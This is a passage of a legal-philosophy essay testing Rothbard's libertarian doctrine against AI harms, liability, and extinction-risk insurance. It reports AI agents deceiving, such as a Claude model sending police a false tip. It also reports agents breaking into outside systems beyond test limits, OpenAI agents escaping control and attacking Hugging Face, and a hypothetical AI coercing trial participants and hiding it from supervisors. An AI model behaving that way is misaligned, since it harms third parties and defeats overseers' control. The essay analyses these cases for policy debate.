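On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on the Philadelphia police's website about unsolved murders to send a false tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, when they found it in their records, marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description.

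Rothbard's law could do little about this. The form invites the public to send messages, so a message takes nothing from the site's owner. This message was false, but Rothbard counted mere lying among the acts that people rightly condemn but the law should leave alone. The police could argue that they had invited only people with information, so the message came in without permission, but by that reasoning anyone who lied to a shopkeeper about why they had come in would be a trespasser. Rothbard might not have accepted that the police justly owned the site, since he considered the taxes that paid for it robbery.

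Running commands on someone's server is a better candidate for an invasion. An intruder's commands leave the owner less capacity, just as a stranger's car leaves the owner less room on a lawn. Rothbard's test of the senses weighs against calling this an invasion, because the owner cannot see or hear the signals, and he required anyone who complained of radio waves to prove harm. But the car is the closer comparison, since radio waves pass through a house without using anything up. An agent that only reads a file is harder to classify because it uses almost no capacity and may leave no sign, much like Lester's walker on the absent owner's land.

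If unauthorized access to a computer system counts as an invasion, strict liability helps the victim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained such access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. In a negligence case, the two sides would argue about how carefully the testers had checked the connection, but this would not matter to Rothbard. He thought Courvoisier should have been liable for shooting a policeman he honestly mistook for an attacker. By the same reasoning, someone who attacks what they believe is a dummy target should be liable if the target is real.

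The most serious known incident also happened in July 2026, when agents running on experimental models made by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Under Rothbard's rules, Hugging Face would have a good claim. Proving the cause is also far easier than with smoke, because computers keep records of what programs do.

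But the defendant holds many of those records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and missed some relevant ones, so a break-in from January became known only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. No victim could have run that search from outside the company, and a victim who never learns of an intrusion cannot sue over it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Rothbard would not allow any agency to make a company report such incidents.

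The remaining question is whom the victim should sue, and the answer depends on what the court thinks an agent is like.

| If an agent is like | Who answers for an intrusion |
|---|---|
| An employee | Anyone who ordered it, and otherwise only the agent, which owns nothing |
| A domesticated animal | The agent's owner, whether or not anyone ordered it |
| A tool | Whoever was using it |
| A native wild animal | Nobody |

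Rothbard could exempt employers from liability because the victim can sue the employee. An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so treating it as an employee would leave victims with no remedy. The exemption for wild animals covers hazards that nature put on the land, so it doesn't apply to Claude, which people made. The remaining comparisons are with a tool and an owned animal. Rothbard denied that a corporation can act, so if the agent is a tool, the victim would have to sue the engineer who started the test, and an engineer could never pay for the damage from a large attack. A dog's owner, however, is liable without having done anything. The comparison with an animal seems better for a system that chooses its own steps, and it would let the victim sue whoever owns the model, ultimately the company's shareholders.

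Even the rule about employees might apply to the testers in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told Claude to make up tasks and carry them out on random webpages. It had forbidden logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". People who send a worker to try things out at random addresses have arguably ordered whatever the worker would ordinarily do there, including filling in a form.

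### Criminals who use a model

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's computers and erases its records. Rothbard would hold the criminal liable and not the model's maker, just as he blamed a car's owner, and not its manufacturer, for the exhaust. A developer with millions of customers usually knows even less than a carmaker about what any one of them will do.

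He would take the same view of several current lawsuits. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) mentions that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of, among other things, giving information to school shooters and offering guidance on self-harm. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. To Rothbard, even bad advice is not a physical invasion. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, he held that even a speaker who urges a crowd to burn and loot commits no crime, because each listener is free to refuse.

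A developer would be liable if it joined in the crime. A company that built a break-in tool for a gang, knowing the target, would be acting in concert with the gang. Under Rothbard's rule for joint wrongs, it would owe the full damages.

Rothbard's rule about roads could make developers liable far more often. He held the owner of a private road liable for drivers' exhaust because it comes from the owner's road. Many models run on the developer's own computers, and customers reach them over the internet. If such a model itself carries out the attack on the hospital, the attack comes from the developer's premises, so Rothbard should hold the developer liable. But if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and someone else runs it, the attack doesn't come from the developer's premises, so the developer resembles the carmaker and would owe nothing.

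This gives developers a strange incentive to publish their models rather than run them themselves. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which it can't do once the model is published, yet only the company that kept control would have to pay. Rothbard could avoid this by giving up the rule about roads, which is hard to reconcile with his ban on vicarious liability anyway. The hospital could then sue only the criminal, who may be abroad, unknown or judgment-proof.

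### Skills that lose their value

A translator whose customers switch to an AI system has lost something valuable, but still owns the same body and knowledge of Portuguese. Rothbard would therefore treat the translator like the maker of ordinary razor blades, who had no right to keep getting the old price.

Ordinary courts would mostly agree with Rothbard, since businesses do not normally owe their competitors damages for winning customers. But most governments tax the winners to support people who have lost their jobs. Rothbard called taxation robbery and objected to forcing one group to guarantee another's income.

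Rothbard's doctrine would permit developers to build AI that could do nearly every job more cheaply than people can. Millions of people who live on wages might lose their livelihoods, but no one would have touched them or their belongings. His argument doesn't depend on the gain to customers, so it would hold even if only the developers' shareholders gained.

Rothbard would also not hold AI developers liable for harm to a person's reputation. If a chatbot made up a story about a teacher and she lost her job over it, she could not sue anyone, because he wanted to abolish the laws against libel and slander.

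### A system that might kill everyone

Suppose that a company is training a system which it thinks might escape human control and kill everyone. Some executives have said something close to this. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 1 in 4. That is higher than the 1 in 6 risk of playing Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver. But a future can go really badly without everyone dying, and Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, not a count of past cases.

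The doctrine gives a court very little to do at any stage:

| Stage | Has anything crossed a boundary? | Has an overt act begun? | What may a court do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company buys chips and hires researchers | No | No | Nothing |
| It trains the system | No | No | Nothing |
| It tests the system in a closed environment | No, unless the system gets out | No | Nothing |
| It releases the system | No | Probably not | Nothing |
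| The system breaks into a computer | Yes | Yes | Hear a claim from the computer's owner |
| The system kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Nothing, as nobody is left to sue or judge |

A court could act only on the break-in, and only in a limited way. The computer's owner could recover the cost of the damage, but if that were $50,000, a company worth billions could easily pay it. The owner could perhaps also get an order telling the company to stay out. Neither remedy would stop the company from training a more dangerous system, because under the doctrine a court could not order it to stop before the harm had begun.

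In an online discussion about whether the risk of extinction from AI violates people's rights, a commenter reviewed the strict libertarian writers and reached the same conclusion. The commenter thought extinction from AI was exactly the sort of vague future threat that Rothbard had refused to act on, for fear of excusing "all manner of tyranny". Block had also allowed nuclear power and flights over people's houses. The commenter also quoted another libertarian's reply to Zwolinski that people who don't want to risk a plane crashing into their house can move somewhere safer.

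The commenter took this result as an objection to this theory of rights, not as a defense of AI companies or an argument against work on AI safety. The commenter argued that, by the most basic moral instinct, anyone who creates a significant risk of destroying humanity violates everyone's rights. The commenter did not know where to draw the line between such risks and ordinary ones, and asked the original poster for an answer.

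The commenter seems right about Rothbard. The usual replies, such as the advice to move house, also fit this case poorly. That advice is harsh for someone who lives under a flight path, but they can follow it, whereas nobody can escape human extinction by moving.

A follower of Rothbard could reply that instincts about outlandish cases are unreliable, and that a government with the power to stop dangerous research would also stop much harmless research. It is reasonable to fear such a power, but that fear is grounds for a court to demand strong evidence before acting, whereas Rothbard's rule would require it to dismiss the case however strong the evidence was.

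### Three stricter readings

The commenter also noticed that Block condemns private nuclear weapons without clearly explaining why they differ from the risks he allows. If his rule about weapons covered AI, courts could act much earlier.

Block and Block would ban any weapon whose owner cannot confine its harm to the guilty. An AI system that could escape human control and copy itself between computers would fit that description even better than a bomb. Distance made atom bombs acceptable in their Jupiter example, but it does not protect people from software on a shared network. Their ban covers only weapons, though, and they exempted power stations and virus laboratories because these have another purpose. A company that sells a model for writing programs and answering questions could claim the same exemption.

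They also let the neighbours decide, within reason, whether something is a weapon. The developers' own warnings would make the neighbours' fears look reasonable. But people can fear that a system will get out of control, as they can fear a reactor, without thinking that anyone built it as a weapon.

A court might instead treat the developer's decision to start the system as the overt act. If a threat is immediate once the harm needs no further human decision, as with a bomb on a timer, then someone who starts a system that will go on to do harm has already done everything needed to cause it. That act would often come before release. OpenAI, for example, was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the last human step was starting the test.

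Rothbard did not excuse a dog's owner because the dog chooses whom to bite. This counts against a developer who objects that the system still had to choose to attack, just as the drinkers in Rothbard's example about Prohibition still had to choose to commit crimes.

Probability is a more serious obstacle to this reading. A timer makes an explosion nearly certain, whereas the developer does not know what the system will do. Barnett required that an overt act tend towards the harm "in some substantial degree", so the court would have to estimate the chance. It could do so for break-ins, because a company that has lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests will probably lose control of them again. The owners of the computers most at risk could reasonably ask for an order before the next test. The court could not estimate the chance of extinction in the same way, because there are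 no past cases to count.

Martin Smith's distinction between a revolver and a toaster might help here. A toaster that burns down the house has malfunctioned, and a developer would say the same of a system that turned on people. But the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knows its models "do not behave predictably" and can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. If so, such behaviour is less like a toaster malfunctioning than like a revolver firing when a loaded chamber comes up. Smith's idea would then give people a complaint against the developer without requiring a fixed limit on risk, although a court could not use it to work out the chance of disaster.

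Tucker's emergency exception, which Rothbard never adopted, is the most promising of these readings because it does not require an attack. A court would only need to find the danger so pressing that people had to use force to save themselves. For AI, that finding depends on how good the evidence is.

### How uncertain the danger is

AI developers produce much of the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about it, the report runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of that danger from "very low" to "low", though it acknowledged that the evidence could still support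 "very low".

METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study, which METR ran for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the report's redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

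Anthropic's rating calls for some caution because the company was judging its own models. It has an interest in finding them safe, although in this case it raised the rating. It can also overlook evidence in its own records, as it did at first with the January break-in.

A court that followed Rothbard would find for Anthropic, because the plaintiff bears the burden of proof and a risk that may be low is far from proof of an invasion. Rothbard would presumably treat ignorance about AI as he treated ignorance about radiation, as a further reason to protect defendants.

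That argument is weaker here than it was for radiation. Doctors learn from each patient, so a plaintiff who loses today may help a later one win. People can learn from small AI incidents in the same way, but the event that would prove a system can kill everyone would leave no one to sue. Also, when the available tests might miss the danger, not finding it is only weak evidence of safety.

Under Tucker's exception, a court that accepted Anthropic's rating would probably not have issued an order against the company, because a low risk is hardly an emergency. But the rating covers only the period up to 15 July 2026, and a later model may be more capable and more dangerous. The court would have to review the evidence again for each new model, including what the developer had left out of its public reports. An ordinary plaintiff might never see that material, and Rothbard would not let a legislature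 require developers to disclose it.

### The suit to halt development

In November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits asked the court to act before any catastrophe. In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies are breaking a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they object to include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

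The groups want a very broad order. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it would stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and stop AI systems from directing research into such systems. The groups draw much of their case from the defendants. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who predicted in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also list past incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico.

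Rothbard would deny the groups standing because nobody has invaded their persons or property. Swenson reports that the groups claim to have diverted money and effort from other work to deal with the threats from AI. That spending would not give them a claim, just as a homeowner who buys a burglar alarm could not make a suspicious-looking neighbour pay for it. The Australian agency and the university might have claims over what agents did to their computers, but the nonprofits could bring those claims only if the agency and the university had assigned them.

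The suit would fail on most of the other questions too. It mainly targets a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the groups have no injury to trace to the defendants. Building a more capable model, like buying a gun, is not an overt act. The defendants are corporations, which Rothbard thought could not act. He would also have rejected the statute and the groups' claim of public nuisance, a wrong to the community at large, because he recognised wrongs only to particular people.

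For the same reason, Rothbard would have turned away California's Attorney General, whose suit over the attack on Hugging Face names "the People of the State of California" as the plaintiff. This case raises a different problem for the doctrine, because Rothbard agreed that such a break-in, if proved, is a wrong, yet he would let the matter end if Hugging Face preferred to settle quietly, even if the same agents might attack someone else next.

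Ordinary law may not help the nonprofits either. Even before they sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical of such suits. The nonprofits filed on 12 November, and Bot Mutiny noted the next day that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. In September, Florida had asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported that the motion was still pending. The eight states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

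If all these plaintiffs lose, legislatures could still require outside tests, incident reports or a licence to train the largest models. Rothbard would forbid all these requirements. He called any such statute "a criminal interference with the property rights of noncriminals". On his view, a developer whose system has not yet harmed anyone is as innocent as the builder whose building is still standing.

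Rothbard would not object to a developer that stopped voluntarily. After Florida's filing, a spokesperson for OpenAI announced a pause in the training of its most capable models, to last until the company had added safeguards. Under Rothbard's rules, OpenAI could have resumed training the next day without those safeguards, unless it had bound itself by contract.

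## Making developers pay or insure before any harm

Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone, but developers could pay for the risk beforehand. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2023 as "apocalypse insurance". He argued that even an uncompromising libertarian should want AI companies either to pay for the danger they create or to stop.

### Soares's apocalypse insurance

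Soares began with the principle that people should pay for the damage they do. If a neighbour's factory spreads lead dust that threatens a child's health, the neighbour should pay, and a large enough charge would persuade the neighbour to use another metal.

Compensation after the harm fails when someone does more damage than they can pay for. Insurance deals with this by pooling money. Suppose 100 people each own $1 million, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage. On average one of them will cause it, so a payment of $100,000 from each would cover the expected losses. People who take the same risk without insurance keep the profit if things go well and leave most of the loss to others if they don't, which Soares called "theft with extra steps".

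Ordinary liability insurance can't cover extinction, because an insurer could sell a developer the policy for almost nothing, knowing that nobody would survive to make a claim. Soares therefore wanted developers to pay everyone they would endanger before being allowed to take the risk. The same principle gives an answer to Friedman's puzzle about the private plane. The pilot may fly, but owes a tiny sum to each person the plane might hit.

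Soares left open how to estimate the risk and whether people who would never be born should count. He thought companies might pay partly with a share of the value their AI creates, but doubted that they should be able to borrow against all of it, since a safer developer might have created the same value a little later. He also admitted that no existing institution could run such a scheme, so he supported a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by governments, although he would have preferred the insurance.

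Rothbard would have rejected the comparison with theft because the developer, unlike a thief, has not taken anything. The comparison is more persuasive to those who think that playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person wrongs the sleeper even when the chamber is empty. On that view, developers need the consent of the people they endanger, and paying for that consent is an ordinary transaction.

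But one person who refused to sell could block Friedman's factory, and among eight billion people somebody would surely turn down any offer. If officials set the price instead, those who refused would have to accept the danger anyway, much as Nozick would make a property owner accept compensation for a ban.

One of Soares's readers, who had worked in insurance law, pointed out that insurers exclude wars and nuclear accidents because they can't calculate the risk. This matters less if developers pay in advance, since nobody has to fund a claim later, but somebody must still set the price. Another reader worried that officials who could charge for predicted harm would use the power against harmless activities. A third asked who would jail researchers whose company refused to pay, and how that enforcer would differ from a state.

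### What the risk would cost

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), host Daniel Filan says that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, a 1 percent risk of death costs $100,000 a person. A developer that imposed this risk on 340 million Americans would owe them $34 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue would need 340 years of revenue to pay that.

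| Chance of killing everyone | Price per person | 340 million Americans | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $3.4 billion | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $34 trillion | $800 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $340 trillion | $8,000 trillion |

At a probability of 1 in a million, the same company could pay every American from about two weeks' revenue, but at 1 in 100, no company could pay. So the scheme could be a modest charge or a complete ban, depending on a probability that experts deeply disagree about.

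The table probably understates the price of the larger risks. Someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not usually accept $10 million for certain death. The figures also leave out future generations, whereas Soares would have multiplied the risk by the value of everything humanity might go on to achieve. But some people might accept a considerable risk for the chance of a much longer life, so a single price would overpay them and underpay more cautious people.

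### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would instead wait for a small accident and then charge the developer for having risked a large one. He starts from the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell described in a 1986 article of that title.

Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1 percent risk of doing $100 billion of damage, and could remove the risk for $50 million. The risk costs the public $1 billion on average, so the precaution is well worth buying. But the company can lose only the $1 billion it owns, so its average loss from the risk is just $10 million. On average, it saves money by skipping the precaution and going bankrupt if the accident happens.

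Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes to fix this with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

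A system that would do this might have done something much worse. Suppose a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so Weil would give each participant another $20 million.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil gives a general formula for each plaintiff's share, S, of the punitive damages:

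S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for. The last fraction gives more weight to accidents whose prevention would also help prevent a catastrophe. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all the harms the developer could pay for.

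The formula becomes simpler if there is only one possible payable harm, L, with probability p, and one possible catastrophe, H, with probability q. Then N is qH, CT is pL and the last fraction is 1. When the payable harm occurs, the developer owes this much in compensation and punitive damages together:

L + qH/p

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a $10 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. The developer has only a one in ten chance of being sued over the accident, so if it is sued, it must pay ten times the $100 million, or $1 billion, for the risk of catastrophe. Adding the $10 million for the accident itself brings the total to $1.01 billion.

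Weil's clinical trial example leaves out the division by p. He charges $2 billion for a risk that costs $2 billion on average, which is enough only if the accident was certain to happen. If its chance was 10 percent, the developer would pay only $200 million on average, and a full charge would be $20 billion. He makes the same omission in his advice on the formula, when he suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has actually done.

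However, dividing by p can make the damages too large for a developer to pay, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. If the chance of the smaller accident falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the damages rise from $1.01 billion to about $100 billion. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, so the developer might well be judgment-proof again. If a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, no court would ever collect anything.

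Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that his plan would work poorly if developers expect near misses to be rare. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones, which is why his formula includes the last fraction.

American courts would have to change their rules to adopt the plan. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. There is also no precedent for charging a defendant for harm that never happened. Weil would rather have legislatures change the law in advance, make developers strictly liable, and require insurance coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. Developers would then pay premiums before any accident.

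Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would make developers more careful, because courts would estimate the risk very differently and a company might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety research. Trout would have the government charge a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the danger in a survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that prove more common than other respondents expected. Developers would take part, but the government could ignore a company's own answer when setting its fee.

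For extinction risk, this works better than Weil's plan, because the government collects the money without waiting for a near miss. But the experts may all make the same mistake, even when they are rewarded for answering honestly.

### Nuclear power and AI insurance today

The United States has dealt with uninsurable accidents before. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price utilities could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to insure themselves up to a limit and capped their liability at that limit, so the public in effect bears the risk of anything worse. Congress has repeatedly renewed the act, most recently until 2065.

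The act helped the industry to exist, but the cap protects operators from the cost of the worst accidents, which liability most needs to deter. The fees for government cover did little to correct this because officials based them on each plant's maximum power output. Trout observes that operators could not lower their fees by running a plant more carefully.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, modeled on the nuclear industry's. Weil opposes copying the nuclear cap on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so rules can make up for the limit on liability, but nobody knows how to write rules that would make every future AI system safe. Allen adds that there are only about a hundred American reactors, all at known sites, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses use the same few AI models, so a single defect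 could hurt all of them at once.

Insurers fear this because they rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. Businesses can still often insure against AI defects that injure people or damage property, and against privacy breaches. But Allen finds that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

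The developers have little more protection. OpenAI has reportedly arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, less than a third of the $1.01 billion in the example above. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and the developer pays them interest. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less interest. The proposal estimates that five companies each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

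Even $500 million is only 0.05% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The bonds also share the flaw Soares found in ordinary insurance, since investors lose nothing extra by backing a company that might kill them along with everyone else. The safety rating would have to make up for this missing incentive to be cautious.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would have a reason to check on each other because they would share the cost of an accident. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), describes how such a mutual could enforce safety standards and review incidents.

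### Laws and bills

American legislators have shown more interest in strict liability than in charging for risk. In 2025 the Rhode Island General Assembly considered bills to make developers liable when their AI systems harm non-users. Developers would not have been liable if the user was at fault, or if the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. Weil endorsed the bills. In February 2026 four representatives introduced another bill on AI injuries. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a New York bill would impose strict liability for injuries to non-users from models that cost over $100 million. It was in committee in January 2026.

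The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophes. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. But Mark Geistfeld (2026), a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

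By contrast, an Illinois bill would limit developers' liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill covers disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Developers would be protected if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The federal government has not settled on an approach. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules, but it is unclear whether the developer or the user should pay. Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted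 cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What Rothbard could accept

Rothbard's principles allow developers to insure themselves but forbid anyone to make them do it.

| Measure | Rothbard's likely verdict |
|---|---|
| A developer chooses to buy insurance, issue bonds or join a mutual | Lawful, as a voluntary contract |
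| A court awards compensation for harm already done | Lawful, if the victim proves the case |
| A court adds Weil's charge for a catastrophe that did not happen | Unlawful, since nobody has suffered that harm |
| A legislature requires insurance | Unlawful, since an uninsured developer has invaded nobody |
| The government charges a fee for training | Unlawful, as a tax |
| A legislature caps liability | Unlawful, since it takes away part of a victim's claim |

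Rothbard objected to compulsory insurance for the same reason he objected to building codes. He would also have doubted that any premium could reflect the true risk, because he thought risk was subjective.

Weil's plan charges only developers that have already hurt someone, but it still conflicts with Rothbard's view that victims may punish wrongdoers only in proportion to the wrong. Even if the rule that criminals pay double applied to the clinical trial, each participant could claim about $200,000, whereas Weil would award each of them $20.1 million. The extra money would also go to the wrong people by Rothbard's standards, because 100 patients would collect the $2 billion although the whole public faced the risk of catastrophe. Soares's payments would at least go to everyone in danger.

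Another proposal, published in Lawfare, would make AI firms jointly liable for damage that exceeds one firm's means. This might encourage them to police each other, but Rothbard would have rejected it for the same reason he refused to make separate polluters pay for each other's smoke.

Rothbard's rules give a victim some power to demand precautions. Since the victim alone decides whether to press a claim, a company whose computers an agent had attacked could offer to drop its case if the developer bought insurance or accepted outside inspections. Allen reports that Hugging Face has already made similar demands, asking OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed. A strong legal claim would improve Hugging Face's bargaining position. But a victim could just as easily settle for cash and leave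 everyone else exposed.

### Conditions set by private owners

Private owners could demand insurance before any aggression occurs, much as Rothbard expected road owners to keep out polluting cars. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and that the insurers fund an institute that rates car safety. In Rothbard's society, road owners could impose the same requirement by turning away uninsured drivers.

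AI developers also depend on other people's property for data centres, network connections and a great deal of electricity. A data centre's owner could require tenants to carry insurance, admit inspectors and halt a training run if a test revealed a serious danger. A tenant that broke the agreement could lose its lease or forfeit a bond. Rothbard could not object, since nobody would have used force. Soares, too, would have preferred people to refuse to trade with companies that didn't pay for their risks.

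If Rothbard's rule about roads also applied to these owners, they would have a selfish reason to insist on such terms, since they would want the developer to cover the cost of any attack.

Large developers could avoid these conditions by building their own data centres and power plants. Those that rent would need to find only one owner with easier terms. Existing contracts also suggest that developers have more bargaining power. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, and Allen finds that even large companies accept such terms because they have so few developers to choose from.

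A developer also can't buy insurance that nobody sells. If every owner demanded $1 trillion of cover, no developer could rent anywhere. Rothbard would allow such a boycott, even though it could stop a project as effectively as a law.

The owners would also have little reason to charge for the danger to anyone else. Suppose a data centre company has 10,000 shareholders and staff, and a tenant's project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. At $100,000 per person, the company would charge $1 billion for the danger to its own people. At the same rate, the charge for the danger to everyone on Earth would be $800 trillion. The tenant might well pay the $1 billion and go ahead, and the rest of the world would have no contract with either company.
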